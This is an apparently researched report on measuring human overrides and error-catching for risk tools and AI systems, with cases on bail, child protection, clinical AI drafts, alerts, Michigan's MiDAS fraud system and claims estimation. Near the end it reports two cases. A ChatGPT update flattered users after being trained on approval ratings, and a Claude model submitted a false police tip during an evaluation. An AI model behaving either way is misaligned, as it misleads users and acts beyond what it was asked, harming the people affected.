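Bail judges have had similar override rates but different results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a risk tool recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

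The researchers compared each judge's results with those the judge would have had by following the tool while releasing the same share of defendants. They held that share fixed because a judge may override the tool to be more or less lenient, without disagreeing about who is riskier. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' choices than under the tool. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

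The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls this evidence suggestive because there were only 62 judges. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which individual judges were good at overriding.

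Fear of blame can raise or lower the override rate. When a defendant commits a crime after release, the public may blame the judge, but nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release. Following a recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Albright (2025) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright considers this consistent with judges feeling less liable for mistakes, so judges may sometimes agree with a tool for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

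The override rate also depends on which changes staff are willing to make. Federal officers overrode only 33 of roughly 22,000 high ratings, or about 0.15%. High was the top rating, so officers could not raise it, and they rarely lowered anyone's rating. The low override rate is therefore not evidence that the tool was most accurate for this group.

### A trial with hospital records

A randomised trial in Colorado shows that the quality of staff decisions can change while their rate of disagreement with a risk score stays much the same. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, in which a child-protection agency handled reports about 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers could see a score similar to Allegheny's for a randomly chosen group of families, but not for the others. The researchers then counted hospital visits that often accompany abuse or neglect,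 such as those for injuries.

Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but the evidence for a fall in a combined index of harm was slightly stronger (p = 0.046). Teams investigated about 30% of reports in both groups, and seeing the scores did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often.

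With access to the scores, the teams left out different high-scoring children. Children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the scores, and only 0.1 above when they could. A rule requiring staff to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have caught many harmed children when the teams lacked the scores, but would have added little when they had them. This comparison involves few children, and the difference has a p-value of 0.07.

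The teams could override a score without thinking it was wrong, because it estimated how much danger a child was in and they had to decide whether an investigation would help. The score summarised the family's history but left out the current allegation, which the teams could read. A child with a long history might score 20 even if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another might have achieved little.

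### When an override changes the outcome

The Colorado researchers used hospital records partly because an agency's own decisions affect the events its model predicts. For example, removal from the home usually follows an investigation. Suppose a tool flags 100 children, each of whom has a 40% chance of removal if staff investigate. Staff investigate 60 of them, and the agency removes 24. Staff override the tool for the other 40, and the agency removes only two of those after a later report.

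In the records, the overrides now look right in 38 of 40 cases. But if staff had investigated all 40, the agency would have removed about 16 children, so the overrides prevented most of the removals that would have counted in the tool's favour. Stapleton and colleagues cite this kind of feedback as one reason to be cautious about any measure of accuracy in Allegheny.

The same problem is more extreme in bail decisions. A detained defendant can't miss court or commit a crime outside jail, so an override that detains someone leaves no outcome to compare with the score, just as a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

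Angelova and colleagues estimated how often detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among their defendants is roughly the rate to expect if everyone below that score were released, including those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. An organisation could use a similar method if it assigned cases to staff at random and some staff rarely overrode the system.

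Overrides are easier to learn from when staff decide not to investigate than when they decide to investigate. The Colorado teams mostly left a family alone after deciding not to investigate, so hospital records could be used to check whether the child came to harm. If a child stayed healthy after an investigation, the child might have been safe all along or might have benefited from the visit. Randomly choosing which children's scores staff can see avoids this problem by measuring the effect of showing scores across the whole group, but it doesn't reveal which individual overrides were right.

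### What to log

An organisation needs at least four pieces of information about each decision to learn from overrides later:

- **A reason code.** Codes should separate "the output is wrong" from "a policy requires this", "the case needs more staff time" and "I have information the system lacked". Federal officers wrote free text instead. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, had to sort 3,121 discretionary overrides with text-mining software. It turned out that 45% of them were really policy overrides.
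- **The original output.** The log should contain exactly what staff saw, along with the inputs and the version of the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the faulty scores for calls before the tool's launch, so they could not compare how staff treated similar cases without it.
- **The final decision.** This includes what staff did instead, since a bare rejection doesn't reveal what they thought was right.
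- **The later result.** The organisation should record it over a fixed period for every case, including those in which staff agreed with the system. It should also note any action, such as detention or closer supervision, that could have changed the result.

The first three are just as useful for newer AI systems. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that clinicians accept, modify or reject each of an AI's treatment recommendations with one or two clicks, and that the software link each rejection to what the clinician did next for the same patient. It stresses building this in from the first patient. This matters even more for generative AI than for a risk score, because running the same model again may produce a different answer.

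*Learning from Disagreement* also treats overrides as signals the AI can learn from. The federal results show the danger of doing that without checking outcomes. A model trained to imitate the officers would have learned to rate almost everyone with a sex-offence conviction as high risk, and would probably have predicted rearrest less accurately.

The later result is the hardest part to apply to generated text and AI agents. A risk score predicts a defined event by a certain date, whereas a generated letter or summary may contain dozens of statements and predict nothing. A person who edits it may be correcting a serious error or changing the tone. An AI agent that asks permission before acting raises the same difficulty as bail. If a person blocks a payment or a change to a database, nobody sees what the action would have done.

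## Doctors correcting AI drafts and alerts

When a doctor edits an AI-drafted reply to a patient, the record shows what the doctor changed but not which mistakes remained. Experimenters can measure how many mistakes doctors miss by planting errors in the drafts. If they plant ten and doctors correct four, the catch rate, or share of errors that staff correct, is 40%.

### Four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran a simulation for *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). In it, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs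 of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*).

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, a doctor missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Just five doctors addressed the ketoacidosis, so a dangerous error was no easier to catch.

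Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others edited the draft but left the mistake in. In a clinic's records, the edited replies would look as though a doctor had checked and corrected them.

After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, but these opinions don't measure the share of errors the doctors caught.

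### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

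Experience may protect people from AI errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of normal scans, while very experienced readers rated just as many scans unremarkable as before. But each group contributed only 30 readings with the AI.

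The most informative recent experiment on language models is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which compares 736 pairs of answers from 46 doctors, one given without help and one with a model's advice. Overall, the advice raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). That is probably higher than the share of all wrong advice that doctors would catch, because these doctors already knew the answer.

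The same experiment suggests that a catch rate depends on how software presents its output. Doctors resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. If the citations caused this difference, a company that added them to its product could cut corrections by more than half without making the model more accurate.

Even doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for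 the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

If the whole loss came from the three faulty recommendations, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the faulty advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not rule out that the course helped somewhat.

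Doctors can also read a scan correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A catch rate meant to measure patient safety therefore has to count corrected decisions, not just noticed errors.

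### Dismissed alerts

Prescribing software was warning doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions long before language models began drafting their messages. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but hospitals log both the alerts and the doctors' responses. Dismissing an alert is an override, and expert reviewers can judge from the patient's record whether it was appropriate, meaning clinically justifiable.

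*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies that measured both. Average dismissal rates ran from 46% to 96%, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the dismissals appropriate. The ranges differ by type of alert:

| Type of alert | Share dismissed | Share of dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
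| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Doctors dismissed more than four-fifths of dose alerts in every study, but the share of dismissals that reviewers judged justified ranged from under half to almost nine in ten. The reviewers usually agreed with each other. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* sampled 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys and reported an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This score shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show whether patients were harmed.

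One reason for a high dismissal rate is that most alerts are irrelevant. Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may well be higher. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382 alerts. Since only 28 were relevant, at least 154 of those 182 were not, so a doctor's acceptance of an alert is weak evidence that it was right.

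Doctors may also override alerts out of fatigue, because they get too many to read carefully. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications that doctors ordered for inpatients. Doctors overrode 95% of the 4.4 million alerts, and in 37.7% of cases the log contained no reason. Reviewers checked a sample of 307 alerts and found that doctors were most often wrong to override those about drug allergies, where a mistake can be fatal.

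A doctor may also dismiss a correct alert for a good reason. Two drugs may interact, but the patient may have taken both for years without trouble, or the doctor may already have ordered blood tests to watch for the effect.

Reviewing the dismissals doesn't fully separate these explanations. Suppose 70 of 1,000 alerts are relevant. An attentive doctor acts on those 70 and dismisses the other 930. A tired doctor dismisses 93% of alerts without reading them, which is also 930 but includes about 65 of the relevant ones. Reviewers would judge all of the first doctor's dismissals appropriate and 93% of the second's, a small difference given that the second doctor acted on only about five of the 70 relevant alerts. A hospital that wants to detect fatigue should calculate the share of relevant alerts that doctors acted on, which means reviewing accepted alerts as well as dismissed ones.

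There is much less evidence on diagnostic AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human gave a second opinion on scans after either an AI system or another person had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few correct AI warnings of cancer. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

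### Edits for style and edits for error

An alert gives a doctor something definite to accept or dismiss, but an edit to a draft may have nothing to do with an error. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, with and without AI drafts. The doctors edited 24% of the drafts they could change directly and 35% of those they changed by giving the AI instructions. The researchers sorted the changes into four groups:

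| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting redundant detail | 63 | 44% |
| Adding missing or local information | 43 | 30% |
| Correcting wrong or ambiguous content | 27 | 19% |
| Rewording for clarity | 9 | 6% |

If only the corrections were errors, counting all 142 changes as errors would overstate the total about fivefold. But some of the additions may have filled dangerous gaps. If all of them did, there would be 70 errors, about half of the changes.

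The amount of text a doctor changes is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. One draft told patients that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye. A doctor reversed the answer by changing a few words, whereas deleting two harmless sentences would have changed much more text. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) similarly calls edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into another, a superficial measure.

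Doctors also left in advice they disagreed with. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair, and a doctor who would have said two weeks left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". An unedited draft therefore does not prove that the doctor agreed with it.

A log is more useful if staff record the type and severity of each error they correct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot of an AI scribe, which drafts a clinical note from a recording of the visit. Doctors evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes for omissions, invented content and other errors, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. Doctors could record the type and severity of every serious error they correct without classifying every sentence they delete.

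### From corrections to missed errors

With the style edits removed, a correction log and a catch rate together give an estimate of how many errors occurred:

**errors that occurred = corrections of real errors ÷ catch rate**

Suppose staff make 200 serious corrections in a year and catch 40% of serious errors. Then about 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 serious errors occurred, and 300 passed through. The catch rate plays the same part here as the reporting probability does for incident reports, and the estimate is just as sensitive to it:

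| Catch rate | Serious corrections | Errors that occurred | Errors that passed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| 40% | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| 60% | 200 | 333 | 133 |

The first row has 4.5 times as many missed errors as the last, although the log is identical. A change in the log is just as ambiguous. If training raised the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the same 500 errors would produce 300 corrections instead of 200, and the AI would seem to have got worse even though patients were safer.

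Some corrections may also replace right answers with wrong ones. If reviewers found that 40 of the 200 corrections had changed text that was already right, only 160 would count as caught errors. At a 40% catch rate, the estimate would then fall to 400 errors, 240 of them missed.

Published catch rates vary at least as widely as those in the example. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, knowing that the AI could be wrong. They disagreed with 44% of 26 planted errors and 10% of correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several figures from medicine. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, doctors reviewed AI drafts, and researchers later found one fabrication in them, a description of treatment that nobody had given.

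| What people checked | Share caught | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI replies to patients, four errors | 25–35% for each error | epocrates |
| AI ratings of teaching videos, 26 errors | 44% | Dong and colleagues |
| Clinical text with omissions, original at hand | 50% | Fox and colleagues |
| Radiology text with missing words | 62% on average, 42–92% by reader | Fox and colleagues |
| Emergency discharge notes, one invention | 5 of 6 doctors | *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* |

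Human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. Missing warnings are harder to spot than garbled words, so checking may not reduce them as much.

### Why a simulated catch rate may not hold at work

Errors are unusually common in these experiments. They affected 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation, 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment and half of the recommendations available to the treatment group in Pakistan. At work, a doctor may see dozens of good drafts in a row. Biro and colleagues warn that people become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable, so doctors may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in a test.

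Other differences raise the rate. A doctor at work may know the patient, and has more reason to be careful because the patient is real. Doctors can also ignore a draft altogether. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. In the simulation, more than a third of doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

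Clinicians filter out many errors when they choose which drafts to use, and a log of edits would not show those errors. In the *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* study, an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used, against a comparison rate of 0.69. But a larger share of the errors in the used drafts were subtle errors of reasoning, such as not telling a patient to seek urgent care. The rate at which clinicians catch obvious errors would overestimate how often they catch these.

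The catch rate also depends on the size of the error. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off on a five-point scale and 55% of those four points off. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower the catch rate by planting bigger or smaller errors.

Most studies of AI systems in clinical use have not measured how often doctors catch the AI's errors. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that studies of scribes in use focus on time saved and workload, and don't show whether doctors catch errors in the notes.

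### Planting errors in a live system

A clinic could measure how often its doctors catch errors by planting some in the AI drafts they already review. Software would insert the errors at random, record whether the doctor corrected each one, and block any reply that still contained a planted error before it reached the patient. The clinic could then estimate how many real errors the drafts contained by dividing the number its doctors corrected by the share of planted errors they caught.

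The estimate needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If doctors catch 40 of 100, the 95% interval for the catch rate is roughly 30% to 50%, so 200 real corrections could mean there were about 400 to 660 real errors. If they catch 160 of 400, the range narrows to about 450 to 570. Both ranges should be somewhat wider in practice, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike.

Reviewing the planted drafts is quick. Sharma and colleagues' doctors spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft they could edit directly, so 400 would take about three hours. Preparing the drafts takes more work, because many planted errors are unusable. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of 34. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for the AI-evaluation company Composo, tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Often the fact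 still appeared elsewhere in the note, or the note no longer read naturally.

If an expert needs 15 minutes per attempt and a quarter of attempts fail, producing 400 different errors would take about 133 hours. Preparing 40 errors and showing each to ten doctors would cut the preparation to about 13 hours, but the result would depend heavily on whether those 40 resemble the errors the AI really makes.

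Fox and colleagues' tests of automated checkers show that performance on planted errors can differ from performance on real ones. One checker caught 24.6% of planted omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. On notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which reviewers had found nothing wrong. Some of the extra flags were probably correct, since the real notes were less complete than the artificial ones. Doctors may not react in the same way as software, but a clinic can't assume that they catch real and planted errors equally often.

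Planting errors also has drawbacks that are harder to quantify. If the block fails, a patient could receive dangerous advice that the clinic wrote on purpose. A clinic can avoid this by testing doctors on a separate set of made-up messages, but then the doctors would know it is a test. Doctors should know that live testing takes place, which may make them more careful. That would be good for patients, but the measured rate would apply only while testing continues. A clinic could keep testing at a low level, but with one planted error in every 50 drafts, it would need 20,000 drafts to collect 400 results.

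The clinic should calculate a separate catch rate for each type of error. Suppose it plants equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, and doctors catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, for an overall rate of 50%. If the log has 120 corrections of obvious errors and 80 of subtle ones, the overall rate implies that there were 400 errors and doctors missed 200. The separate rates imply that there were 150 obvious errors and 400 subtle ones, and that doctors missed 350 in total, including 320 subtle ones.

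## How late harm appears: Michigan's fraud system and a ChatGPT update

A doctor who corrects a faulty draft creates a record of the error within minutes. People outside the organisation that runs a system often take much longer to complain, and some learn only years later that it harmed them. Complaints and appeals have no fixed period like the one a test of loan defaults applies to every loan, so anyone who counts them has to estimate how many are still to come.

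The reporting delay can be years or days. In Michigan, an automated system accused people of benefit fraud for 22 months, and the state needed another two years to work out how often it had been wrong. OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of ChatGPT within five days.

### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

On October 1, 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The system ran without human backup until August 7, 2015, according to Government Technology, and some of its cases dated back to 2007. State law set a 400% penalty for fraud, as the Associated Press (2017) reported, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 debt before interest. The agency collected these debts from people's wages and tax refunds.

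The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) gives two dated histories, one of them Grant Bauserman's. He collected benefits until March 2014. On December 3, 2014, the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He objected on time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not declare its findings void until September 30, 2015, almost ten months after the notice, and it later returned the money.

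There were earlier signs of trouble, but they were hard to interpret. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit that FOX 17 (2016) covered. Most of those appeals can't have been about MiDAS fraud findings, because people appealed only about 5,000 of the findings from the whole period. The agency's penalty and interest fund had also grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM, a small-business association. Its growth didn't depend on complaints, but a system that caught real fraud well would also have increased the fund.

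In August 2015 the agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. Bauserman filed a class action a month later. In February 2016 the state's auditors reported that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. The agency's own error rate became public in December 2016, more than three years after the launch. The agency had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases and concluded that the fraud finding was wrong in 93% of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the Associated Press (2017). The state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017 and settled another lawsuit in February, when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) also confirmed that staff were reviewing about 50,000 cases.

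### Why people objected late or never

The other claimant in the Supreme Court case, Teddy Broe, missed the deadline for an appeal. The agency found against him on July 15, 2014, but sent its messages to his online account, which he had stopped using when his benefits ended. He wrote to the agency in April 2015, nine months after the finding. The agency took his tax refunds in May and rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered and cleared him in November.

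Broe's reason for missing the notice would have applied to many others. The agency was reviewing past claims, so many of the people it accused were no longer claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. Their first tangible sign of the finding could be a missing tax refund, possibly months later.

Receiving a notice did not always give people what they needed to appeal, either. FOX 17 (2016) later reported that an April 2016 audit had concluded the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Someone who doesn't know which week's earnings are in dispute can't easily find the pay slip that would settle it, especially if the claim is several years old. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditors found that poor notice in 2014 had prevented people from appealing on time.

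An uncontested finding also ruled out other remedies. In a case before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2022), a woman had asked the agency to waive her debt, and it refused because debts from fraud don't qualify for a waiver. Nobody at her hearing had asked whether she had received the agency's fraud questionnaire.

### What the agency found when it checked everyone

In August 2017 the state finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. These results come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the last column follows from them:

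| How the agency originally decided | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All unappealed findings | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The system produced these findings over 22 months, so every month that it kept running added about 2,000 findings that the agency later reversed.

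A reversal means that the agency no longer considered the person's case fraud. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so they still owed the overpayment but not the penalty. The table also can't show that investigators halved the error rate, because the computer referred only some cases to them and those may have differed from the rest.

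The cases an agency finishes first are not a random sample, and both of this agency's early reversal rates were higher than its final ones. For computer-only findings, the rate fell from 93% to 85% once the agency had reviewed all of them. If the first 22,427 cases are among the 40,195 computer-only findings, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest. For cases with some human involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the rate at 47.5% in May 2017, and the final rate was 44%.

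The number of people wrongly accused is less certain than the number of cases. Michigan Public (2022) put it at about 40,000, but that is also the number of residents whose cases the agency was reviewing in February 2017. The final review covered 49,910 people. If the agency reversed its findings for 70% of them, roughly 35,000 were wrongly accused.

Appeals would have been a poor way to discover all this. People appealed 4,955 of the 67,739 findings, or 7.3%. If judges upheld 8% of those, the formula for Medicare appeals gives a range of 7% to 99% for the overall share of wrong findings. The true share in Michigan was about 72%, whereas for Medicare denials in 2019 it was near the bottom of the range. People who never saw a notice couldn't choose whether to appeal, so many wrong findings, about ten in eleven, went unappealed.

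### Compensation, and who missed it

The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017 but fought claims for further damages. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline for bringing a claim ran from when the state first took a person's property. Bauserman had sued on September 9, 2015, so the class could include only people whose property the state first took on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Someone whose tax refund the state took in 2014 was too late to join, even though the state didn't publish an error rate until the end of 2016.

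In July 2022 the court held that the remaining plaintiffs could seek damages. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. A judge gave it preliminary approval in January 2023 (Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023)), more than nine years after the first automated findings.

### A ChatGPT update withdrawn within five days

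On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI completed the release on Friday. It watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not published the number of complaints. It had expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, so people noticed it without being told to look.

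The fault was easy to notice because users could see it in the reply itself, without waiting for an outcome. Regular users could compare the replies with those of the week before. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. At that rate, a trial with 50,000 users would probably have produced none.

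OpenAI had run a small trial of this kind, along with several other tests. The offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In the trial, which compared the two versions on a small number of users, people seemed to like the new one. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

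Testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine, so one bad outcome doesn't show how much weight OpenAI should have given their unease. To find out, a company would have to record testers' unease before every release and check later how often a problem followed.

### Why user ratings favoured the fault

User ratings are outcome evidence. They are plentiful and easy to collect, and a company can turn them into rates because it knows how many replies it has sent. But they measure whether people liked a reply, and people tend to like flattery. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 8% of flattering replies and 5% of candid ones. If an update makes this fault six times as common, raising the share of flattering replies from 10% to 60%, the approval rate rises by more than a quarter, from 5.3% to 6.8%.

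More ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Complaints were more useful because users could describe what was wrong. If a few thousand users write that the chatbot praises everything, OpenAI can learn of a fault that it would miss in millions of thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI had also used the ratings in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of reply that reward signals score highly, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. So the company trained the model partly to win approval and then took approval in the trial as a sign that the model had improved. Although the trial's users were new, this method has much the same weakness as testing a credit model on the data used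 to build it.

Part of the problem is that people rate a reply within seconds, before they have followed its advice. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking some users a few weeks later whether the advice had worked would give slower but better evidence.

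For the same reason, the five days OpenAI took to recognise and remove the fault don't show how long the harm took to appear. A person who quit a job that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement might not regret it until the autumn, and might never connect the decision with the update.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let more users try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgement, even when the user trial looks good.

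### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Harm can also go unnoticed even when it is recorded immediately. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and no customer had requested this. Anthropic included the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data but didn't rule out submitting forms.

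Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had been in their files all along, but it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it, and Anthropic, which had a record of what the model did, had not yet noticed the problem.

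### Estimating the reports still to come

Insurers have long dealt with reporting delay, because at the end of any year some accidents have happened but nobody has yet claimed for them. Actuaries, who estimate such costs, call these claims "incurred but not reported". The basic correction is a division:

**expected final reports = reports so far ÷ share that normally arrives by this age**

Suppose half of all reports arrive within three months of the use they concern. Three months after a given month of use, a company with 50 reports about that month should expect a total of about 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100.

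The share comes from earlier months. In this invented example, the company looks back in January at its system's use in four months of the previous year:

| Month of use | Reports within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 9 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 64 | 78 | 87 |
| April | 60 | 86 | 102 | – |
| July | 50 | 75 | – | – |
| October | 50 | – | – | – |

Between the third and sixth months after use, reports about January, April and July grew from 150 to 225, a factor of 1.5. Between the sixth and ninth months, reports about January and April grew from 150 to 180, a factor of 1.2. Between the ninth and twelfth months, reports about January grew from 78 to 87, a factor of about 1.12. If hardly any reports arrive after a year, the 50 reports about October should grow to 50 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.12, or about 100.

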